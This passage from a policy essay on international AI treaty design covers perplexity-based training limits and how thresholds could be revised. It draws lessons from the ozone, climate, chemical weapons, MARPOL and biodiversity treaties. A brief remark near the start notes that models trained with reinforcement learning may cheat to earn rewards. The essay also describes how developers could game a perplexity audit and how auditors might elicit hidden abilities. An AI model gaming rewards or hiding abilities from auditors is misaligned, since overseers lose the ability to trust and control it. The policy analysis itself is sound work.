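A limit that forbade any loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Lorica reports that Anthropic also expects such a limit to push companies to use more reinforcement learning. That could make models harder to control, because a model may learn to earn its rewards by cheating.

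Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the gap from 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. At a fixed perplexity, their capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, against 13.3 points for the best open models overall. If the same held for the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most halve the pace of progress. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 35% to 75% of the previous pace, and companies that could no longer improve their pretraining might put far more effort into everything else.

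Comparing different companies' models also takes care, because the loss per token depends on how a model divides text. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models divide each word into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models both give the next word a probability of one quarter. A model that treats the word as one token has a loss of 1.39 per token, while a model that splits it into two tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a loss of 0.69 per token, although the predictions are equally good. Ivanov adjusted the scores so that they did not depend on how each model divides text. Inspectors could do the same, using recent text that no model had seen in training.

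Deliberate manipulation would be harder to prevent. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it gives every Z a probability of zero, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would easily catch that trick, but a company could choose training data that worsened the score more subtly. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and retrain models to bring out hidden abilities.

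They also warn that companies would keep discovering better methods while a limit was in force. If a company later broke the limit, or the parties relaxed it, the company could use all these methods at once and quickly make up the lost progress. Limits on computing power have the same problem. Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because even a temporary delay is useful and the companies could improve the standard later. That is a good argument for a voluntary standard, which companies can correct within weeks. A treaty that takes years to amend should not rely on perplexity alone, particularly since the measure works so poorly on existing models.

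Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. The company plans to let outside evaluators check such figures. These measurements would help the parties see when a limit on something else had stopped working, though none of them is a ready-made limit.

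### Who could change the number

All the parties could decide together. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Miotti and Wasil for states to meet at least once a year to review a computing threshold. At the threefold rate, a yearly review would keep the limit within a factor of three of its intended level, provided the parties always agreed and each change took effect immediately. If changes needed consensus, any party could block them and keep the old limit, and requiring ratification would add years. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, also cited by Scholefield and colleagues, think thresholds may need revision every couple of months, which is more often than a diplomatic conference could manage.

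A weighted majority would prevent small states from outvoting the ones that build advanced AI. Suppose four imaginary states vote in proportion to their share of the parties' computing power, and a change needs two-thirds of the total:

| State | Share of computing power |
|---|---|
| Ardia | 45% |
| Bersk | 30% |
| Corvia | 15% |
| Delmar | 10% |

Ardia and Bersk can pass any change together, and no change can pass without Ardia. If Bersk opposes a change, Ardia needs both Corvia and Delmar to pass it. Corvia and Delmar cannot stop a change that Ardia and Bersk support, even though a dangerous system could harm them too. If a change also needed the support of three of the four states, Ardia and Bersk would have to persuade one of the others. The ozone protocol has a similar safeguard, requiring majorities of both rich and poor countries. Weighting votes by computing power also means that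 a government could gain votes by building more data centres. Fixed weights would prevent this but would become unfair as the industry spread.

An expert body could change the limits faster. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a technical body proposes changes under the supervision of an Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China. Either country can veto a change. The technical body's director-general can change a computing threshold immediately when waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

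An automatic formula would change the limit without a decision. The annex could divide its limit by three every year, as the worked example assumes, but errors in the rate would compound. After five years, the limit would be almost eight times too strict if the computing power needed for an ability had fallen twofold a year, and 32 times too loose if it had fallen sixfold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range that includes both rates. The parties could correct the formula using new estimates, but whoever produced the estimates would then have much of the power that the formula was supposed to remove.

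Under Pachocki's proposal, each limit would stay in place until monitoring had improved enough, rather than until a set date. This connects the limit to the reason for having it. But someone has to decide whether monitoring has improved enough, and the developers, who know the most about this, also have the most to gain from saying it has.

### Whether governments would give up control

The obvious objection is that no great power will let others set limits on a technology it considers vital to its economy and armed forces. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist. Even assuming it did, they give the two leading AI powers a veto.

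The EU's member governments let the Commission revise a threshold for AI. A developer that crosses it takes on extra duties but can still sell its model, and few of the leading developers are European. Members of the chemical weapons treaty also accept binding changes to its lists, but these changes mostly add reporting and inspection. Neither case shows that a government would let an outside body halt its most valuable companies.

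The World Trade Organization's experience supports the objection. Its members agreed that its dispute panels' rulings would stand unless every member opposed them. The United States came to believe that the appeals body was exceeding its powers and blocked new appointments to it. By December 2019 the body had too few members to hear cases. A powerful state can therefore disable a delegated power without leaving the treaty that created it.

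Drafters can make delegation easier to accept by restricting it. For example, the treaty could let experts set a threshold between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, so each government would know the strictest possible limit before it joined. At the threefold rate, the experts would use up this tenfold range in about two years. After that, governments would have to agree on a new range or accept a limit that became weaker every month. A wider range would last longer, but governments would have to accept more uncertainty when they joined.

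An expiry date would reassure a government that it was not giving up control for good, but the drafters must decide what happens if the parties cannot agree on renewal. If the experts' power then ends, a single opponent can end it by blocking renewal. Under the AI Act, the Commission's power instead renews automatically after five years unless the Parliament or the member governments object. The parties to an AI treaty could use the same arrangement and require a majority to end the power, although a state that feared being outvoted would probably prefer the power to expire unless the parties renewed it.

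Emergency measures require less of governments because they last only a short time. Suppose researchers find a method that makes training five times more efficient, and on 1 March the director-general in the draft by Scher and colleagues lowers the threshold for banning new models from 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²³ FLOP. An American company has to postpone a run that the inspectors had already approved. If the United States refuses to confirm the change, the old limit returns at the end of the month and the company can start training. The director-general gains 30 days for negotiation but cannot impose a lasting limit on either power. The draft could instead keep the new limit in force unless both powers rejected it. That would protect better against a sudden discovery, but it would let China keep an American company's project on hold, so the United States would be unlikely to sign.

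## What the cases share and where they differ

Governments have agreed that other states may outvote them on ozone-depleting chemicals and on the list of nerve agents. They have not agreed to this for their national emissions or for the weapons their own armies use. The treaties also differ in how they treat outsiders and how they detect cheating:

| Treaty | What the annex or protocol holds | Who decides changes | Opt in or out | Time from adoption to effect | States outside | Checks on compliance |
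|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, tighter limit | Limits on listed chemicals | Two-thirds of parties voting, with majorities of developing and other countries | Neither, binds all | 10 months (1992) | Trade bans | Reported data, air measurements |
| Montreal Protocol, new chemical | New entries on the lists | The parties, then each state by ratifying | In | 26 months (Kigali) | Trade ban on HFCs from 2033 | The same |
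| Kyoto Protocol | A target for each industrialised country | The country concerned and three-quarters of the parties | In | 8 years (Doha) | No penalty | Reports that experts review |
| Paris Agreement | No annex, only a register of national targets | Each party for itself | Neither | At once | No penalty | Reports, and a committee that cannot punish |
| Pandemic agreement | Unfinished rules on sharing pathogens and vaccines | Three-quarters of parties if consensus fails, then two-thirds must accept | In, or out for some technical annexes | Not in force | Their companies can still sign contracts | Contracts with manufacturers |
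| MARPOL | One annex for each kind of pollution | Two-thirds of the annex's parties voting | Usually out | At least 16 months | Port inspectors hold their ships to the same rules | Certificates, log books, port inspections |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Three lists of chemicals | Executive Council, or two-thirds of the conference after an objection | Neither, binds all | 6 months (Novichoks) | Trade bans and certificates | Declarations and international inspectors |
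| Convention on conventional weapons | One protocol for each kind of weapon | Consensus | In | 6 months after the 20th acceptance | Protocols do not normally apply in wars with them | No inspectors |
| Council of Europe AI convention | No annexes or protocols yet | Committee of Ministers, then every party | In | No changes yet | No penalty | Reports to the parties' conference |

Only the ozone and chemical weapons treaties let a change bind parties that voted against it. In both, governments had already accepted the main sacrifice when they joined. MARPOL comes closest to imposing a costly new duty by vote, because port inspections mean a state gains little by declining a change.

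The times in the table start at adoption, so they leave out the negotiations, which can take longer.

The chemical weapons treaty is also the only one with its own international inspectors. States accepted these inspections in 1993, after the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their chemical weapons. An AI treaty with strict limits would need comparable inspections of a technology that both leading powers are still expanding.

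### Years between a convention and its protocols

The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity has two main protocols. Under the Cartagena Protocol, an exporter of genetically modified seeds generally needs the importing country's consent before the first shipment. Under the Nagoya Protocol, companies and researchers that use another country's plants, animals or microbes generally need its permission and must share the benefits.

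The dates in the UN treaty database give these gaps, in years:

| Convention and protocol | Convention adopted to protocol adopted | Protocol adopted to protocol in force | Convention in force to protocol in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone, Montreal Protocol | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Climate, Kyoto Protocol | 5.6 | 7.2 | 10.9 |
| Climate, Paris Agreement | 23.6 | 0.9 | 22.6 |
| Biodiversity, Cartagena Protocol | 7.7 | 3.6 | 9.7 |
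| Biodiversity, Nagoya Protocol | 18.4 | 4.0 | 20.8 |
| Tobacco, protocol on illicit trade | 9.5 | 5.9 | 13.6 |

Villalobos and Maas use the last of these measures, which makes the ozone case look faster than it was. The ozone convention took three and a half years to enter into force, and states negotiated the protocol in the meantime, so counting from the convention's adoption is fairer.

The time between a convention and its protocol reflects political difficulty as much as legal design. The two biodiversity protocols have the same parent convention and each needed 50 ratifications, yet Nagoya came almost 11 years after Cartagena. Governments did not decide to negotiate Nagoya until 2004, so nobody was formally working on it for most of the 18 years between the convention and the protocol. The Paris Agreement took effect in under a year mainly because it required so little of its parties.

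### Which treaties achieve their aims

A few case histories cannot show how well treaties work in general. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises a much broader study that they and their colleagues published in 2022. The team looked for every quantitative study of the effects of treaties among more than two countries, found 224, and combined the results of the 82 better ones.

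The team converted each result into a Z-statistic so that it could compare outcomes as different as pollution and child labour. A Z-statistic is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures the estimate's uncertainty. If a treaty cuts pollution by 10% and the standard error is 5 percentage points, Z is 2. A larger study that finds the same 10% cut with a standard error of 2.5 points gets a Z of 4. Z therefore depends on the study's precision as well as the size of the treaty's effect.

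Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect overall. In these five fields, the only design choice that seemed to help was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from treaty bodies. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency did not. Treaties negotiated in larger forums tended to have smaller effects, perhaps because getting many countries to agree weakens the text.

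If these results carry over to AI, a UN treaty that relies on reporting may not work well. But finding no measurable effect does not prove that a treaty did nothing. When nearly every state has joined, as with the ozone treaties, researchers have few non-members to compare with the members.

The study also found larger effects at signature than at ratification or entry into force. The Doha Amendment fits this pattern, since the European Union had laws to meet its target long before the amendment bound anyone. An AI treaty might likewise influence governments before it takes effect, though mostly those that already support it.

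Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement, which is a strong conclusion to draw from the clauses in treaty texts. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos argues in a 2011 paper that states sometimes leave punishment out of a treaty on purpose. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty has no punishment provisions, while the international coffee agreements of the 1960s described theirs in great detail. Yet the UN Security Council has imposed heavy sanctions over the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea, which a researcher who only counted clauses would miss.

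### Easy designs for easy problems

*The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2016) studies a random sample of agreements registered with the UN on economics, the environment, human rights and security. The sample matters because most research concerns a few famous treaties. About 70% of the agreements let members withdraw, but only 19% have an escape clause, which lets a member suspend its duties in certain circumstances. Just over half provide for monitoring. Almost half of the economic and human rights agreements have formal punishments, while far fewer of the environmental and security agreements do.

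Koremenos argues that these differences are deliberate. States tend to provide for outside enforcement when they are tempted to cheat, but do not need it when they only have to agree on a common technical standard, because nobody gains by departing from the standard later. Among disarmament agreements, 63% give an international organisation a role in monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements.

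If states design treaties to fit the problem, comparing treaties with different designs can be misleading. Suppose states make ten treaties on easy problems and ten on hard ones. Those on easy problems succeed 80% of the time and those on hard problems 20%, whether or not they have enforcement clauses.

If eight of the easy treaties and two of the hard ones have enforcement clauses, treaties with clauses will succeed 68% of the time and those without 32%. If two of the easy treaties and eight of the hard ones have them, the figures reverse. A researcher who could not tell which problems were hard would conclude that enforcement roughly doubles the success rate in the first case and halves it in the second.

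Real data could understate the effect of enforcement clauses if states add them where cheating is tempting, or overstate it if states accept them only where they already intend to comply. Simmons, a political scientist who reviewed research on treaty violations, notes that ratification is also not random and calls the methods for correcting this "highly imperfect".

The same problem affects the lessons of the ozone treaties. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, a review of two decades of research, describes a distinction between "benign" problems, where states want much the same thing, and "malign" ones, where their interests conflict. Some researchers class ozone as benign for the European Community, at least when explaining how quickly it met its targets. Limiting advanced AI looks like a much more malign problem, since each leading power would gain by continuing while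 the other stopped.

### Whether wider membership means weaker duties

*Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan 2004) shows that whether a treaty can have both many members and strict duties depends on whether every member has to follow the same rule. Many negotiators and scholars assume that a treaty cannot have both.

If 11 states are numbered from state 1, which wants the least pollution, to state 11, which wants the most, and those that join set a common limit by majority vote, the middle state among them decides. With all 11 in the group, the limit is the one state 6 prefers, but with only states 1 to 5, it is the stricter one state 3 prefers. Admitting reluctant states weakens the rule for everyone, which is why some scholars recommend starting with a small group.

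Gilligan then lets each state have its own limit. One state proposes who should join and how much each should do, and the proposal takes effect only if every invited state accepts. A reluctant state can now join with a mild target without loosening anyone else's, so excluding it would only lose its contribution. This result comes from a mathematical model and was not tested on data, but the Montreal and Kyoto protocols did give countries different limits.

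An AI treaty could vary some duties in this way. For example, a poor country could contribute less to a shared fund or get more time to set up a regulator. A ban on dangerous training leaves much less room for such differences. If Bersk could use up to 10²⁴ operations in training and Ardia up to 10²⁶, everyone would still be exposed to whatever Ardia built. The treaty would therefore probably still face the trade-off between membership and strictness on the duties meant to prevent a catastrophe.

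Strictness also has several parts, and not all of them discourage states from joining. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, examined more than 200 global environmental treaties. Fewer states joined treaties with specific obligations, but monitoring and enforcement provisions did not reduce membership, and treaties that offered assistance attracted more members. These findings concern the treaties' written terms. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of world trade agreements, distinguishes such terms from depth in practice, meaning how much membership changes what states do. Governments may have accepted monitoring so readily because it was mild.

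### States that join only the easy parts

The biodiversity convention has 196 parties. The NUS Centre for International Law counted 173 parties to the Cartagena Protocol in April 2026, and the United Nations' page on the *Nagoya Protocol on Access to Genetic Resources* lists 142. That leaves 23 parties to the convention outside Cartagena and 54 outside Nagoya. Fourteen states, including Australia, Colombia, Italy and Poland, signed Nagoya in 2011 or 2012 but never ratified it.

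Argentina shows how a state can choose which protocols to join. It is a major exporter of genetically modified soybeans, and it signed the Cartagena Protocol in 2000 but has not ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. It did ratify the Nagoya Protocol, which entitles it to a share of the benefits when foreign companies use its plants and animals. A country with a large AI industry could likewise stay out of a safety protocol.

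Villalobos and Maas propose a hybrid convention with fewer duties that states could avoid. They cite the study by Hoffman's team to support the convention's economic incentives. But trade treaties mostly reward states for trading, which they already want to do, so the treaties' success does not show that trade benefits would persuade a government to restrict its most valuable technology.

The convention could also tie protocols together, so that a state could join the one on access to AI only if it accepted the one on safety. This might work well for countries that need help with computing power or skills, but it would do little to influence the United States or China, which would supply most of the help.

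Postponing a duty is another way to get states to accept it. In 1978, states rescued MARPOL by keeping its chemical rules compulsory but delaying their start. A safety protocol could begin with reporting and add limits three years later, on a date set in the text. Governments would still be accepting the limits when they joined, so the delay would help those that need time to prepare more than those that object in principle.

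A protocol could also have an end date. Most agreements in Koremenos's sample have one, including more than 80% of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones. Koremenos's earlier article, *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), finds that states use end dates more when they are less certain how an agreement will turn out. The outcome of an AI agreement is uncertain in this way, and a government might accept for five years a limit that it would refuse permanently. But the protocol could lapse just as AI systems became more dangerous.

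### One model under several protocols

A ship can carry separate certificates for oil, sewage and air pollution because separate equipment handles each. By contrast, one AI model may be able to help design a virus, manipulate voters and choose military targets, all with the same weights. Three protocols could then apply to it, each with its own tests and regulators.

Political scientists call a group of partly overlapping institutions a regime complex. Pratt (2019) describes these institutions as competing for authority over the same issue, with none ranked above the others. Overlap can also make one treaty work against another's aims. The switch to HFCs, for example, helped the ozone layer but added to global warming.

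Suppose an access protocol requires Ardia to share advanced models with poorer members, while a safety protocol forbids it to release the weights of any model that could help make a virus. Ardia and Bersk have joined both protocols, but Corvia has joined only the one on access. Under Article 30 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, when two states have joined the same two conflicting treaties, the later one prevails between them. When only one of the states has joined both, the treaty they have in common applies. Ardia therefore has to share the weights of such a model with Corvia under the access protocol, but it has promised Bersk under the safety protocol not to release them, so it must break one of its promises.

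Drafters can prevent this by stating in the access protocol that it is subject to the safety protocol. Under Article 30, such a clause takes effect, and Corvia would have accepted it by joining the access protocol. But it would be hard to get Corvia to join, because members of the safety protocol could then reduce Corvia's benefits through rules it cannot vote on.

The Nagoya Protocol does not apply where a more specialised agreement covers the same subject, but states can interpret this kind of clause differently. Argentina declared that Nagoya does not apply to genetic resources covered by the international treaty on crop plants, or by other compatible agreements "in effect on the date of its entry into force". Under this interpretation, a later agreement might not displace Nagoya. If WHO's members finish their annex on pandemic pathogens, Argentina could argue that a company using a virus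 from Argentine territory must also comply with Nagoya.

A new protocol may also repeat duties that already exist. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (2026) argues that the biological weapons treaty and a Security Council resolution already provide a legal basis for requiring makers of custom DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, and that the two texts need only clarification. The drafters of an AI protocol on biological risks could leave screening to those texts and concentrate on AI models.

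One body could test the models themselves for all the protocols, and each protocol would specify its own response to the results. Developers would not have to repeat the same test, but the strictest response would still decide what happened to the model. If one protocol required a licence and another confined the model to an international laboratory, the developer could not use the model elsewhere even with a licence.

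### Approval at home

A change that binds a state under international law may still have no force in its courts. In the United States, the Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty. The United States signed the biodiversity convention in 1993, but the full Senate has never voted on it, so the country cannot join either protocol. The Senate approved the Kigali Amendment on HFCs in September 2022, almost six years after the parties adopted it. The vote was 69 to 27, only five votes more than the amendment needed.

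Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol bind the United States without a new Senate vote. Congress prepared for this in the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, which require the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up its timetable when the protocol's parties speed up theirs. Other decisions of the parties have less force. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court held that conditions the parties had placed on exemptions for methyl bromide were political commitments that American courts could not enforce as law. The court warned that enforcing them would raise constitutional problems, because an international body might then be making American law.

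An AI treaty that let a council lower a computing threshold would face the same objection. Congress could answer it by authorising an American regulator to adopt new thresholds within a fixed range, though a later Congress could repeal that law. Without such a law, the United States could be bound by the treaty to a stricter limit that it had no power to impose on its own companies.

Under an opt-out procedure, a legislature that meets rarely or is busy with other matters may miss the deadline for objections. To prevent this, a country could require its government to inform the legislature as soon as the objection period begins.

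In the EU, the Parliament has to consent to most major treaties, as it did for the Council of Europe's AI convention. But when a treaty body is about to adopt a binding change, the member governments decide the EU's position under article 218 of its founding treaty, usually by qualified majority. The Parliament is informed but has no vote. The EU can therefore act quickly on a change to an annex, but the Parliament has less control over that change than over the original treaty.

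Outsiders may also find it hard to tell who is responsible for what. The EU joined the Nagoya Protocol in 2014, but six of its 27 member states have not joined separately. When it joined, the EU declared that it is responsible for the obligations "covered by Union law in force", and that its powers continue to develop. An Italian company has to follow the EU's rules on foreign genetic material, although Italy is not a party to the protocol.

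For AI, the division of authority between the EU and its member states would depend on the subject. The EU already regulates commercial models and could accept duties concerning them on behalf of all its members. National security remains each member state's responsibility, so a protocol covering military or intelligence uses would need separate ratifications from up to 27 countries.
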